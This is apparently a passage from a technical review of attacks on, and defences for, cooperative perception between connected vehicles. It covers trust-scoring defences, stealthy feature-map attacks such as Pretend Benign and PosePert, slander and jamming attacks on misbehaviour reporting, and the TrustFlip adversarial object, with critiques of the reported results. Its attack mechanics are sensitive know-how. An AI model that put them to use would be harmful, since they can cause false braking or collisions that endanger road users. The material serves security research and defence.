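1. It shrinks each map by averaging neighbouring patches, which makes small positioning errors less important, and normalises the values.
2. For each vehicle i, it adds up the differences between that vehicle's map and all the others. The total is dᵢ.
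3. It calculates the trust score Tᵢ = 1 − e^dᵢ / (e^d₁ + … + e^d_N).
4. It multiplies the vehicle's attention scores and weights by Tᵢ, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

If two honest vehicles have totals of 12 and the attacker has 20, the attacker's trust is below 0.001 and the others' is above 0.999. The attacker then has almost no influence on the fused map, even if its features would otherwise receive a lot of attention.

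The fractions that LUCIA's formula subtracts from 1 always add up to 1, whether there are no attackers or several. Two attackers whose maps differ equally from the rest therefore cannot both score below 0.5. In a group of two, both vehicles always score 0.5, so the scores cannot be used to identify which one is lying. Wang and colleagues tested only single attackers.

The table shows how often the victim still detected the object that SOMBRA was meant to hide. ROBOSAC is the defence that compares random groups of collaborators.

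| Fusion model | Target visible to victim, ROBOSAC | Target visible to victim, LUCIA | Target not visible, ROBOSAC | Target not visible, LUCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 3.66% | 93.95% | 1.46% | 52.75% |
| CoAlign | 3.17% | 94.93% | 1.51% | 59.97% |
| Where2comm | 81.67% | 94.69% | 41.19% | 71.92% |
| V2VAM | 7.11% | 85.86% | 2.44% | 37.68% |

The paper reports a success rate of 94.93% in the abstract and 94.69% in the introduction. The first is for CoAlign and the second is for Where2comm, both for targets that the victim's own sensors could detect. The introduction presents the 94.69% alongside a lead of up to 91 percentage points over ROBOSAC, but that lead is for CoAlign. The lead on Where2comm is 13 points.

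Neither figure covers objects that the victim cannot see itself, which are the ones it most needs collaborators to detect. For these objects, LUCIA preserved detection in 38–72% of frames. Suppressing the attacker's map also removes any true information in it, so an object that only the attacker could see is lost whether or not LUCIA suppresses the map.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about LUCIA and copies the victim's exact feature map, then changes the copy in steps of 0.01, a tenth of the usual size, to keep it similar to the original. LUCIA preserved the target in 87% of frames on AttFusion and CoAlign, 90% on Where2comm and 56% on V2VAM. The claim that LUCIA stays above 90% against adaptive attackers therefore holds only for Where2comm. An attacker could also include the trust score in the gradient calculation, which might be more effective than copying the victim.

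LUCIA's main advantage is speed. It added about 1 millisecond per frame on the test vehicle's computer, while ROBOSAC added between 0.3 and 1 second.

Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LUCIA, later tested it against other attacks. With a trust threshold of 0.1, LUCIA flagged 91% of SOMBRA attackers and 3% of honest vehicles. Against the targeted feature-map attack by Zhang and colleagues, it flagged 27–30% of attackers and about the same share of honest vehicles. That attack changes only a small square of the map, and averaging largely hides the change.

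LUCIA also flagged 27% of honest vehicles in the removal scenes before any attack began. Flagging exactly one vehicle in every scene would give a rate between 26% and 29%, depending on how one weights scenes of different sizes. This is probably because, without an obvious attacker, the formula flags the honest vehicle with the most unusual view, which may be the only one that can see around a corner.

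### When no vehicle is trusted in advance

An attacker could corrupt the ego vehicle's own data, for example by firing a laser at its LiDAR scanner, and the data would then be useless as a reference. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRBI, which uses the previous frame's detections as the reference instead.

PRBI matches the boxes in two successive frames and divides the number of matches by the total number of distinct boxes. If both frames contain 10 boxes and 9 of them match, the similarity is 9 / (10 + 10 − 9), or about 0.82. In simulated traffic, the average similarity was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 during one. PRBI starts looking for attackers when the similarity falls below 0.35.

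In each frame, the method divides the vehicles into those it currently rates as most suspicious and the rest. It fuses each group's data separately and compares the detections with those from the last reliable frame. If a group's detections are similar enough, the method records a pass for every vehicle in that group. Yu and colleagues call the grouping pseudo-random because it depends on earlier results but is meant to produce roughly the same statistics as random grouping.

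Those statistics reveal the number of attackers. A random group has a probability of about 1/2ᵏ of containing none of k attackers, since each one is as likely to be outside the group as in it. If η is the share of checks that vehicles pass, the estimate is

k ≈ log₂(1/η)

For example, if five vehicles are each checked four times and five of the 20 checks are passes, η is 5/20 = 1/4 and the estimate is log₂ 4 = 2 attackers.

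PRBI then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each vehicle is honest. The prior is a weighted sum of the previous estimate (35%) and the vehicle's share of passes (65%). A vehicle that has never passed therefore has zero probability of being honest. PRBI identifies the attackers once its estimate of how many there are has stabilized and equals the number of vehicles with zero probability. Until then, it fuses data only from vehicles that have passed at least once.

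With five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for the splitting method from CP-Guard. It identified every attacker, even when four of the five vehicles were dishonest, and usually took two to four frames. With two attackers in the standard setting, it misclassified 6% of honest vehicles.

The number of checks stays low in larger groups, but the search takes much longer. With 15 vehicles, the estimate took about 100 frames to settle, or 20 seconds at the dataset's five frames a second. With 20 vehicles, it took up to 500 frames, or 100 seconds.

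With two attackers among five vehicles, three types of attack reduced V2VNet's AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 80.7 to between 10.7 and 17.0. PRBI raised it to between 68.8 and 71.9, compared with 56.4 for a single vehicle working alone. According to the abstract, PRBI restores precision to 79.4–86.9% of its level before the attack, but those percentages are the share of the lost AP that PRBI recovers, averaged over two IoU thresholds. The abstract therefore understates the result, since AP at an IoU of 0.5 returned to 85–89% of its level before the attack.

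All three attacks cause errors across the whole scene. If an attacker adds one ghost to a scene with ten unchanged boxes, the similarity is 10/11, or 0.91, and PRBI doesn't start its search. A single ghost in the right place can make a car brake, although Yu and colleagues argue that attacks with little effect on similarity do no serious harm. PRBI also assumes that the first frame is correct and that the set of attackers doesn't change.

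### What each score depends on

| Method | Who or what must be reliable | Reference | History needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | The central computer and enough trusted participants | Reports weighted by trust | Each participant's record |
| SABER | The ego vehicle and others that can see the object | Other vehicles' reports | Each vehicle's record for each object |
| LUCIA | The ego vehicle's software and most of the feature maps | Similarity between maps | None |
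| PRBI | The first frame and at least one vehicle | The previous frame | Passes for a fixed group |

An honest majority matters most where vehicles judge one another. Suppose two attackers and one honest participant, each with a trust of 0.5, can all see an empty stretch of road. The attackers report the same ghost there and the honest participant does not. With a uniform prior, MATE gives the ghost a trust of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / (2 + 1.5), or 0.57. It then scores the attackers' reports at 0.57 and the honest participant's at 0.43, so the attackers' advantage grows with each further frame. In LUCIA, two attackers with similar false maps can make the honest vehicle look like the outlier.

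Only vehicles that can see the disputed area count toward the majority. If only three can see it, ten honest cars around the corner cannot help. SABER has the same limitation.

Hallyburton and Pajic suggest that strong priors could make up for the lack of an honest majority. If the honest participant is a roadside unit with a trust of 0.95 and the two cars start at 0.3, the ghost's trust falls to 1.6 / 3.55, or 0.45. This depends on the operator keeping the unit secure, which is doubtful if only four screws protect it.

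Scores based on past behaviour also depend on cars keeping the same identity. Liu and colleagues assume that every message has an identifiable sender, but cars change their pseudonym certificates. If each new identity starts with a uniform prior, an attacker whose trust has fallen to 0.1 can return to 0.5 by changing identity. Ten consistent reports then raise its trust to 11/12, or about 0.92, and a car can supply all ten in one message that lists ten objects.

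A low starting score would make this less attractive, but it would also penalise every honest car that changes its certificate. A receiver could try to link the old and new identities by the car's position, but pseudonyms are meant to prevent that kind of tracking. The attacker's supply of certificates somewhat limits how often it can change identity. To stay ahead of SABER in late fusion, an attacker with a lasting ghost would need a new identity roughly every half second. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by recalculating LUCIA's scores from scratch in every frame, but this means LUCIA keeps no record of attackers it has already caught. PRBI, by Yu and colleagues, needs the group to stay the same until it has identified the attackers, which takes less than a second with five vehicles but more than a minute with twenty.

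## Attacks that stay below detection thresholds

Honest vehicles never agree perfectly, so every defence that compares their data has to tolerate some disagreement. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by placing errors where the victim has no view of its own. The attacker can also shift the reported position of a real, nearby car slightly enough that the change looks like ordinary measurement error.

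### Finding the victim's blind spots

Tao and colleagues designed an attack called blind area confusion to test GCP, their defence that checks movement over time. It works as follows:

1. The attacker joins the group and receives the victim's feature map.
2. The attacker runs the shared detector twice, once on the victim's map alone and once on that map combined with their own. Objects that appear only in the combined result lie in the victim's blind spots.
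3. Starting from the detected objects, software labels neighbouring patches of ground as visible or blind until it has covered the whole map.
4. The attacker calculates a perturbation by gradient steps. Errors in blind areas count for more, and any place counts for less once the detections there differ too much from the truth, which discourages conspicuous errors.

In the tests, the attackers updated the map of blind areas only once every two seconds. Under this attack, with two attackers on V2X-Sim, GCP's average precision (AP) was 6–13% higher than that of four other defences.

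### Imitating a helpful collaborator

An honest collaborator confirms what the victim detects, settles doubtful cases and adds objects that the victim cannot detect. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, built an attack that appears to do the same while reversing the effect. It sorts the ground plan by how confident the victim is and what the fused data support:

| Part of the scene | What the attacker does |
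|---|---|
| Objects the victim detects with a confidence above 0.7 | Weakens them only down to set limits |
| Detections below 0.3 that the fused data support | Suppresses them |
| Detections below 0.3 that the fused data do not support | Strengthens them |
| Real objects that only the attacker detects | Suppresses them |
| Empty ground near the attacker and far from the victim | Adds ghosts |

If s is a box's confidence, the attacker minimises −log(s) for false objects, which pushes s towards 1. For real objects, they minimise −log(1 − s) multiplied by the box's IoU with the original detection, which pushes s towards 0. For the objects in the table's first row, a penalty applies once confidence or IoU drops below a set limit. Most of the victim's confident boxes therefore stay in place, so ROBOSAC accepts the attacker.

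This version needs full knowledge of the victim's model. The supplement to *Pretend Benign* defends that assumption by arguing that vehicles with different models cannot collaborate without a trained alignment module, and that training one effectively makes the setting white-box. In its transfer tests, where the attacker's model differed from the victim's, AP at an IoU of 0.7 fell only from 81 to 76 or 77 for one victim, but from 89 to 50 in the worst case.

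Computing perturbations quickly enough is another obstacle. The 2025 paper proposed predicting upcoming feature maps from earlier ones to compensate for delays. But in later measurements by the same group, computing one perturbation took 1 to 9 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card. On OPV2V with the V2VNet model it took 5.1 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 70 m.

### Pretend Benign without the victim's model

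*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, from November 2026, addresses both problems. "Zero-query" means the attacker neither knows the victim's model nor receives its detections.

The attacker prepares the attack offline on five substitute models. Each model sorts the scene into regions, and the attacker combines the results. An object counts as confidently detected only if all five models agree, while a doubtful detection counts as real if most of them agree. The attacker then searches for one perturbation that works on all five models. Because this takes several seconds, the attacker trains a small neural network to predict the regions and builds a dictionary of perturbation patterns that recur across scenes. On the road, the attacker only has to look up patterns and place them, which takes 40–56 milliseconds.

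The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5 without a defence, and how often two defences accepted the attacker. The group developed FLD, a consistency check, alongside the original attack. V2XSet is a simulated dataset with roadside units and realistic noise. The victim used V2VNet.

| | OPV2V | V2XSet | V2V4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP without an attack | 91 | 86 | 53 |
| AP, original attack | 53 | 56 | 32 |
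| AP, fast zero-query attack | 61 | 76 | 35 |
| ROBOSAC accepts the attacker, original / zero-query | 100% / 100% | 96% / 96% | 99% / 98% |
| FLD accepts the attacker, original / zero-query | 100% / 98% | 93% / 82% | 86% / 100% |

Both defences rejected every attacker who used PGD, so the choice of region makes a large difference. The fast zero-query attack lowered AP by 13 to 41 points across six victim models on OPV2V.

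The victim models were also more familiar to the attacker than "zero-query" suggests. The six models combine two feature extractors with three fusion methods, and for each victim, the attacker trained on the other five. The attacker had therefore already trained on models that used the victim's extractor and models that used its fusion method, but not on one that used both.

The attack also depends on feature maps received from other vehicles and would do much less harm without them. When the attacker had only their own observations and the vehicles' relative positions, FLD accepted the attacker in 37% of cases instead of 98%, and AP with FLD running was 82 instead of 61.

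### Defences against Pretend Benign

The zero-query paper also proposes a defence, STTrust, which compares each collaborator's features with the ego vehicle's, then checks whether the objects on the collaborator's map move consistently from one frame to the next. It keeps a record for each sender, so that a new collaborator must pass five checks in a row before the ego vehicle uses its data, and repeated anomalies lead to a permanent ban. The ban works only if a sender keeps the same identity, which pseudonym certificates are meant to prevent.

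On OPV2V, STTrust rejected 95–100% of the Pretend Benign attacks and restored AP to 88, one point below its value when the attacker is always rejected. But it accepted honest collaborators only about 70% of the time. Without the record of past behaviour, it accepted honest collaborators 94–96% of the time but rejected only 39–80% of the attacks.

The paper reports full recovery on V2V4Real, where AP returned to 55. That dataset has only two cars, so the ego vehicle recovered by rejecting its one collaborator. AP with an honest collaborator was 53, so in this test sharing brought no benefit for the defence to preserve.

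He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, consider several stealthy attackers at once. A few attackers with similar feature maps can make honest vehicles look like outliers, which He and colleagues call a pseudo-consensus. Their defence, published in July 2026, combines three signals:

- how closely a vehicle's whole feature map agrees with the others
- how much it differs from them in smaller areas, measured at several scales
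- whether the layout of objects it implies fits the ego vehicle's own view

The resulting trust score sets the weight given to each vehicle's features. The researchers tested GLST with Where2comm, a fusion model that saves bandwidth by sending only the patches most useful for detection. They argue that this selective sending helps an attacker, because false features with high confidence are more likely to be sent and to receive attention, and a sparse message leaves less data to cross-check.

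With four Pretend Benign attackers on OPV2V, GLST kept AP at 69, while AP dropped severely with defences that rely on a single signal. This AP uses a lenient IoU threshold of 0.3, at which a box 2 m wide can be about 1.1 m off to one side and still count as correct. The attackers also worked independently. Attackers who deliberately made their maps similar would be a harder test of the problem GLST is meant to solve.

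The zero-query paper tested GLST with other fusion models and found it much weaker. With V2VNet on OPV2V, GLST raised AP only from 53 to 59 against a single Pretend Benign attacker. The two results are compatible if GLST depends on Where2comm's attention mechanism, but they give little reason to expect the same protection in other systems.

### Learning where and when a defence is weak

An attacker in a group protected by CAD also receives the occupancy maps that the vehicles exchange and can use them to find places that no honest vehicle can see. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) based an attack called MVIG on this in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*.

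The attacker represents the group as a graph. Each node is a vehicle, described by its position and a summary of which areas it marks as free, occupied or unknown. The weight of the link between two vehicles is the mutual information of their maps, which measures how well one map predicts the other. It is zero for unrelated maps and ln 2, or about 0.69, for identical maps that are half free and half occupied.

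A neural network processes the graphs from five successive frames and predicts where a false object would be hardest to expose two frames later. The attacker then uses gradient steps to create or remove an object there. The attack continues into later frames only while the predicted chance of success stays above a threshold. If the defence does not share occupancy maps, the attacker estimates them from the feature maps, using the method from the blind-area attack.

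The researchers tested the attack on Adv-OPV2V, the dataset built for the earlier targeted feature-map attack. The table shows how often each defence succeeded against attacks in a single frame.

| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted feature-map attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blind-area attack | 23.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% | 90.5% |
| Earlier targeted attack, spoofing | 12.0% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 83.5% |
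| MVIG, spoofing | 14.8% | 17.2% | 13.0% | 32.0% |
| Earlier targeted attack, removal | 14.2% | 21.4% | 15.0% | 90.1% |
| MVIG, removal | 12.2% | 21.3% | 14.2% | 78.2% |

The reported reduction of up to 62% is the relative drop from 83.5% to 32.0% for spoofing against CAD. MVIG has almost no advantage over earlier targeted attacks against the other three defences, because they already missed most of those attacks. Even GCP, which the same group designed to catch errors in blind spots, stopped only 28% of the blind-area attacks in a single frame, though it stopped 86% when they persisted for three frames.

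CAD's true-positive rate fell from 71.2% to 58.7%, a smaller drop than in its success rate, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 9.1%. CAD recovered somewhat when MVIG's ghosts persisted for three frames, stopping 63.2% of them. Removal attacks remained difficult to hide because the attacker cannot choose where a real car is.

Much of MVIG's success comes from continuing an attack only when a threshold is met. Without that threshold, CAD succeeded against 85.3% of the spoofing attacks. An attacker on the road would therefore have to wait for a suitable gap in the honest vehicles' coverage, and the tests do not measure how often such a gap appears where a ghost object would be dangerous.

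### Are blind-spot errors too far away to matter?

Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that attacks in blind spots are harder to detect but have less impact, because the victim can usually observe for itself the nearby objects that matter most for driving. In a Pretend Benign scene that they present as representative, the nearest false object is more than 20 m from the victim. They also say that blind spots are often several lanes away.

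MVIG's results partly support them. When the area where the attacker could place a ghost grew from 15 m to 50 m across, CAD's success rate fell from 40.2% to 14.8%, and more distant ghosts were easier to hide.

A distance of 20 m is not always safe. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and it travels another 7 m if it reacts after half a second, so a ghost 20 m ahead in its lane would require immediate braking. The ghost that stopped the right turn at Mcity was also in the victim's blind spot. The danger depends on whether the false or missing object affects the victim's path, which the AP figures for Pretend Benign do not measure.

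### Half a metre instead of a whole car

PosePert (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) targets cars that the victim can see. The attack shifts the detected position of a real car by up to half a metre.

CAD raises an alarm when the conflict area exceeds a threshold, which Zhang, Zhang and Mao put at about 2.7 m². If a car 4 m long and 2 m wide appears half a metre too far to one side, the false box covers 4 × 0.5 = 2 m² of free ground, which is below the threshold. Its IoU with the correct box is 6 / 10, or 0.6. A ghost car of the same size on an empty road would cover 4 × 2 = 8 m² of free ground, well above the threshold.

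The margin depends on the detection threshold, which the researchers report inconsistently. The appendix to the same paper gives 1.7 m², which a sideways shift of 0.43 m would reach. *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang and Mao, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the attack, assumes 0.8 m², which a sideways shift of 0.2 m would reach. A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks but also flag more ordinary map errors.

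Defences that compare whole feature maps can miss the attack because it changes roughly 50 of about 140,000 patches, or less than 0.04%. On average, it lowered the attacker's trust score in LUCIA only from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to affect how the network weights the attacker's data.

### How PosePert moves a detected car

An attacker could try to remove the car from its real position and create a ghost beside it. With such a small shift, however, the two positions overlap, so the same patches would have to both hide and show a car. PosePert instead makes the car's features appear in the wrong place:

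1. **Create the false features.** The attacker simulates laser scans of a car at the false position from four virtual scanners around it, then runs the shared feature extractor on the points.
2. **Amplify them.** Honest vehicles still send features for the real position. The attacker multiplies the false features by a factor β so that they carry more weight.
3. **Correct them.** A small neural network, trained in advance on the attacker's copy of the model, adjusts each patch. Its inputs are the attacker's own features, the real and false positions, and the locations of the honest vehicles.

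If two honest vehicles and the attacker have equal weight in the fusion step, the features for the real position outweigh the false ones by two to one, and doubling the false features restores the balance. In one example, amplifying the false features by β = 1.5 raised the detected box's IoU with the false position from 0.31 to 0.71. Above β = 2.5, the overlap began to decrease because the detector had never processed such large feature values in training.

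The calculation took 36 milliseconds on a server, about half as long as a single gradient step in the earlier targeted attack. The researchers tested it on 300 cases from OPV2V and 200 from the real-road dataset V2X-Real. They aimed for random shifts of 0.5 to 2 m and small rotations, and counted an attack as successful if the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the false one.

| Version | AttFusion, OPV2V | V2VNet, OPV2V | CoBEVT, OPV2V | AttFusion, V2X-Real |
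|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier gradient attack, adapted | 14.0% | 9.0% | 15.1% | 18.5% |
| False features only | 41.7% | 67.7% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| With amplification | 59.3% | 90.3% | 77.3% | 59.0% |
| With amplification and correction | 75.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 76.0% |

Some of these cases would count as successes even without an attack, because when the attacker aims for a sideways shift of half a metre, the correct box already has an IoU of 0.6 with the false one. The adapted gradient attack barely changed the average IoU on OPV2V, so its 9–15% success rate probably approximates the rate without an attack. The abstract's success rate of over 90% uses a looser measure that counts any movement of the box towards the false position.

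PosePert also worked against a system in which vehicles use different feature extractors. An attacker who trained on one extractor succeeded in 87.5% of cases against a victim with another, compared with 73.3% against a victim with the same one. Zhang, Zhang and Mao conclude that the attack exploits positions rather than the details of a particular network. However, they report only one pair of different extractors, and the victim in that pair may have been easier to attack.

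### From a small shift to a braking decision

A half-metre error in a car's detected position is dangerous mainly because of how other software uses that position. A tracker links detections from successive frames to estimate each car's speed and direction. A prediction model then estimates where the car will go, and the planning software brakes if the predicted path comes too close to its own vehicle.

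Suppose a car is driving straight ahead in the next lane, and the attacker shifts its apparent position towards the victim by a total of 0.17, 0.33 and then 0.50 m over three successive frames. At ten frames a second, the car seems to move sideways 0.5 m in 0.3 seconds, or about 1.7 m/s. If the prediction model simply extended this movement for two seconds, it would place the car another 3.3 m to the side, in the victim's lane.

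Real trackers weaken the effect by smoothing out sudden changes. In the tests, shifts of up to half a metre per frame added up to about 1.4 m of tracking error, which typically led to an average prediction error of 3–5 m.

The attacker has to plan these shifts without knowing how traffic will move. PosePert's software selects a car close to the victim, predicts how both will move and searches for the false path that brings them closest together. It repeats the prediction and search in every frame, keeping the false position within half a metre of the real one.

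The researchers applied the attack to 102 cases from OPV2V, drawn from 13 recorded scenarios, and 45 from V2X-Real. They counted a case as dangerous if the predicted distance between the two cars fell below 3 m, which they expect would trigger emergency braking. When the attacker knew the victim's prediction model, 24.5% of OPV2V cases were dangerous with AttFusion, 38.2% with CoBEVT and 46.1% with V2VNet. When the victim used a different prediction model, the rates were 38–50%.

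The rate was only 7–11% on V2X-Real, so the figure of up to 50% applies to simulated data. The 2024 study suggests that some cases would count as dangerous even without an attack. In its 46 simulated scenarios, the share of dangerous cases was 6.5% without an attack and 26.7% with one. That share would have been 80.4% if the victim's prediction model had received exactly the path the attacker wanted, but adding a tracker alone reduced it to 39.1%.

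### False braking and late braking in a closed loop

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran PosePert in the driving simulator CARLA. The victim car detected and tracked other cars, predicted their motion and controlled its own speed. The attacker was its only collaborator.

In 12 runs, the attacker shifted a car from the next lane towards the victim's path. The victim braked in 9 of them, although the road was clear, and slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

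In another 10 runs, a stopped car partly blocked the victim's lane, and the attacker shifted the car's perceived position out of the way. The victim braked late in 4 of these runs, with the time to collision falling from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5 seconds. Braking this late can still prevent a collision, because a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 22 km/h stops in about 3 m, the distance it would travel in half a second at its original speed. But some runs ended in collisions, including impacts at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

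These runs show that a shift of half a metre can change how a simulated car drives, even when the car's own scanner can observe the other vehicle. There were too few runs to estimate how often this would happen. No honest collaborator opposed the attacker, speeds were low, and on some roads where the victim had braked, it did not brake when the researchers repeated the run. The attack also failed when the tracker smoothed out the shift or when the other car was far enough ahead that the victim did not need to react.

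### Checking features object by object

PoseGuard, the defence that Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose, avoids diluting a small change across the whole feature map. It works in three stages:

1. It selects objects that could affect the victim's driving, for example by testing whether a shift of half a metre would bring an object's predicted path into conflict with the victim's.
2. It compares each object's position in the fused result with its position according to the victim's own sensors, and continues only if they disagree.
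3. It cuts out the part of each vehicle's feature map around the object and compares these pieces. If they differ more than in 95% of cases without an attack, it raises an alarm.

The table shows each defence's detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so flagging cases at random would also detect 5% of attacks. "Large shifts" are the single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 m. "Small shifts" are the driving scenarios with shifts limited to 0.5 m, in which the attacker knew the prediction model.

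| Test | CAD | LUCIA | MADE | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, large shifts | 50.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 96.0% |
| V2VNet, large shifts | 46.7% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 99.3% |
| CoBEVT, large shifts | 72.7% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 98.0% |
| AttFusion on V2X-Real, large shifts | 21.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 80.5% |
| AttFusion, small shifts | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 80.0% |
| V2VNet, small shifts | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 57.6% |
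| CoBEVT, small shifts | 5.0% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 77.0% |
| AttFusion on V2X-Real, small shifts | 5.5% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 48.9% |

ROBOSAC and MATE detected at most 5% of the large shifts. PoseGuard did better than these defences and raised an alarm in all 22 closed-loop runs, but on real data it missed about half of the small shifts.

The single-frame tests also used only PoseGuard's third stage and assumed that the first two had already selected the right object. In practice, the second stage could discard a shifted car whose box still overlaps strongly with the victim's own detection. PoseGuard also does not restore the correct position after raising an alarm, so it remains unclear what the victim should do next.

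PoseGuard's main weakness is that it mostly detects the amplification. The researchers explain its success by the unusually large values that β produces, but they also say that it first normalises each piece of the feature map, which would remove a simple difference in size. When attacks used neither amplification nor the learned correction, PoseGuard detected only 9–15% of them across the four single-frame tests, and the attacks succeeded in 42–68% of cases. On V2X-Real, when an attacker uses only the false features, leaving out the amplification lowers the success rate from 59% to 58% and PoseGuard's detection rate from 68% to 9%.

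## Attacks that make defences distrust honest vehicles

Defences sometimes flag honest vehicles by mistake, and an attacker can cause these mistakes deliberately. If other vehicles stop trusting an honest car, they lose information about anything only that car can see. The attacker may not need to falsify any shared data to achieve this.

### False reports and colluding accusers

5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an industry association for connected cars, warns of "slander attacks", in which an attacker sends the misbehaviour authority false reports to get an honest car's certificates revoked. An attacker with several valid certificates can pose as several accusers, or flood the authority with more reports than it can analyse.

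ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) requires each report to include the original signed message, so an accuser cannot invent a message that the accused car never sent. The standard sorts accusations by what the message contradicts, which largely determines how much the authority can check:

| The message contradicts | What the authority can check |
|---|---|
| Itself, for example with an impossible speed | Everything, from the message alone |
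| Earlier messages from the same sender | Everything, from the signed messages |
| The accuser's map or other local knowledge | The parts for which it has its own data |
| The accuser's sensors | Only the readings that the accuser supplies |
| Messages from other vehicles | That they conflict, but not which one is false |

An accomplice could create a conflict of the last kind by sending a signed message that places a second car where the victim is.

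Privacy rules make colluding accusers harder to expose. ETSI has reporters sign with pseudonym certificates, which the authority must not be able to link to a lasting identity. In the US design, described in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018), a separate body shuffles reports from different cars so that the authority cannot trace a reporter's route. The US system, unlike Europe's, also has linkage authorities, which can help determine whether several certificates belong to one device. 5GAA describes using them against ghost vehicles, and the same method could expose one car posing as five accusers.

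5GAA suggests holding reporters accountable without compromising their privacy or penalising them by mistake. A faulty sensor, for example, may cause an honest car to report others wrongly. Its later paper, *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), calls for fair and proportionate responses and notes that no standard defines them. A compulsory software update would harm a wrongly accused driver much less than revocation.

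Requiring several witnesses helps only if enough of them are honest. Bißmeyer, Njeukam and colleagues (2012) simulated a central authority and found that three honest witnesses could significantly lower a fake vehicle's reputation. But colluders could obscure an attack when they made up 37% of the neighbouring vehicles, so they don't always need a majority.

### Voting out a neighbour

Revocation is slow, so *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (Moore, Raya and colleagues, 2008) compared two ways for cars to exclude a neighbour themselves.

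In LEAVE, cars broadcast signed accusations, and each receiver weighs them against the number of cars nearby. Once four cars support an exclusion, they can tell others to ignore the accused car too. A group of attackers large enough to reach the threshold can therefore exclude any honest car. Moore and colleagues did not simulate this attack because the outcome was clear, but uncoordinated false votes had no effect in their simulations.

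In Stinger, a single accusation makes neighbours temporarily ignore messages from both the accused car and its accuser, which discourages false accusations. Each receiver also accepts only one accuser per accused car, so an attacker can make that receiver ignore at most one honest neighbour.

The team simulated 150 cars in a city area of 5.8 km², with attackers controlling 10% of them. When the attackers only sent false traffic information, Stinger caused cars to ignore 2.8% of their honest neighbours. When the attackers also made false accusations, the share rose to 21.2%. However, with one attacker whose lies were detectable within 200 m, cars remained exposed for an average of only 4.1 seconds under Stinger, compared with 11.4 seconds under LEAVE.

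Each simulated car had one lasting identity. With pseudonym certificates, an attacker could sacrifice one identity and continue under another, so it would lose much less by making false accusations in Stinger.

LEAVE also tolerated independent honest mistakes, even when each car had a 10% chance per minute of falsely accusing a neighbour. But voting offers little protection if something on the road causes several honest cars to make the same mistake about the same neighbour.

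### Making an honest car's signatures fail

An outsider can damage a car's reputation without filing a misbehaviour report. Twardokus, Ponicki and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Discreditation Attack against Trust Management in Connected Vehicles*, used brief jamming to corrupt the signatures on one car's messages. A receiver can detect that a signature has failed but not why, so a defence that counts failures attributes them to the sender.

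In a laboratory test with software-defined radios, each car started with a score of 1,000 points and lost one for every message whose signature failed verification. The jammer corrupted about 80% of the messages it targeted. At ten messages a second, the victim lost about eight points a second, and its score reached zero in about two minutes, before a pseudonym with a typical five-minute lifetime would expire.

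Jamming every fifth message took the full five minutes. It removes only about 480 points in that time, so ordinary radio errors, which alone removed up to 500 points over the same period, must have removed the rest.

The team built this simple scoring scheme themselves, and a better one would not treat every failed signature as evidence of lying. Revocation on this basis would also be difficult under ETSI's standard, because a report must prove that the accused car sent the suspicious message, which is impossible with a corrupted signature.

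### TrustFlip

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, found a way to make honest vehicles contradict one another through what they see. Here the "victim" is the honest collaborator that the attacker wants to discredit, not the ego vehicle. Their attack, TrustFlip, works as follows:

1. The attacker places a specially shaped object on the road, for example by towing it.
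2. The victim, directly behind the object, fails to detect it. Vehicles viewing it from other angles do detect it.
3. All the vehicles honestly share their data, and the victim's data contains no object at that location.
4. The defence on another vehicle notices that the victim disagrees with the rest and lowers its trust score or excludes its data.
5. The other vehicles may then miss road users that only the victim could see.

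The attacker needs no credentials, radio or access to any vehicle, but designing the object requires full knowledge of the detection model and the defence.

The object has to be invisible from one direction and visible from others, and these aims conflict. The detector's confidence that the object is a vehicle is c. As in Pretend Benign, the design software minimises −log(1 − c) to hide the object from the victim and −log(c) to keep it visible to the others.

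Both views include some of the same surfaces, such as the roof, so a change that hides the object from behind can also hide it from the side. If both views always gave the same confidence c, the sum −log(1 − c) − log(c) would be lowest at c = 0.5, where the object is neither reliably hidden nor reliably visible. When Liu and colleagues optimised a plain box for both aims, the victim missed it in 73% of frames, but the other vehicles detected it in only 37%.

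They therefore started with three shapes that already met one of the aims. The first was a car-shaped object altered only at the rear, and the second was an ordinary car with a small panel behind it. The third was hollow, so laser pulses from behind passed through it while those from the side hit a panel. With the PointPillars detector and no shared data, the victim missed the car-shaped object in 91% of frames, compared with 9% for an ordinary car. The other vehicles detected the car-shaped object in 61% of frames, compared with 75% for an ordinary car.

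### How often defences blamed the victim

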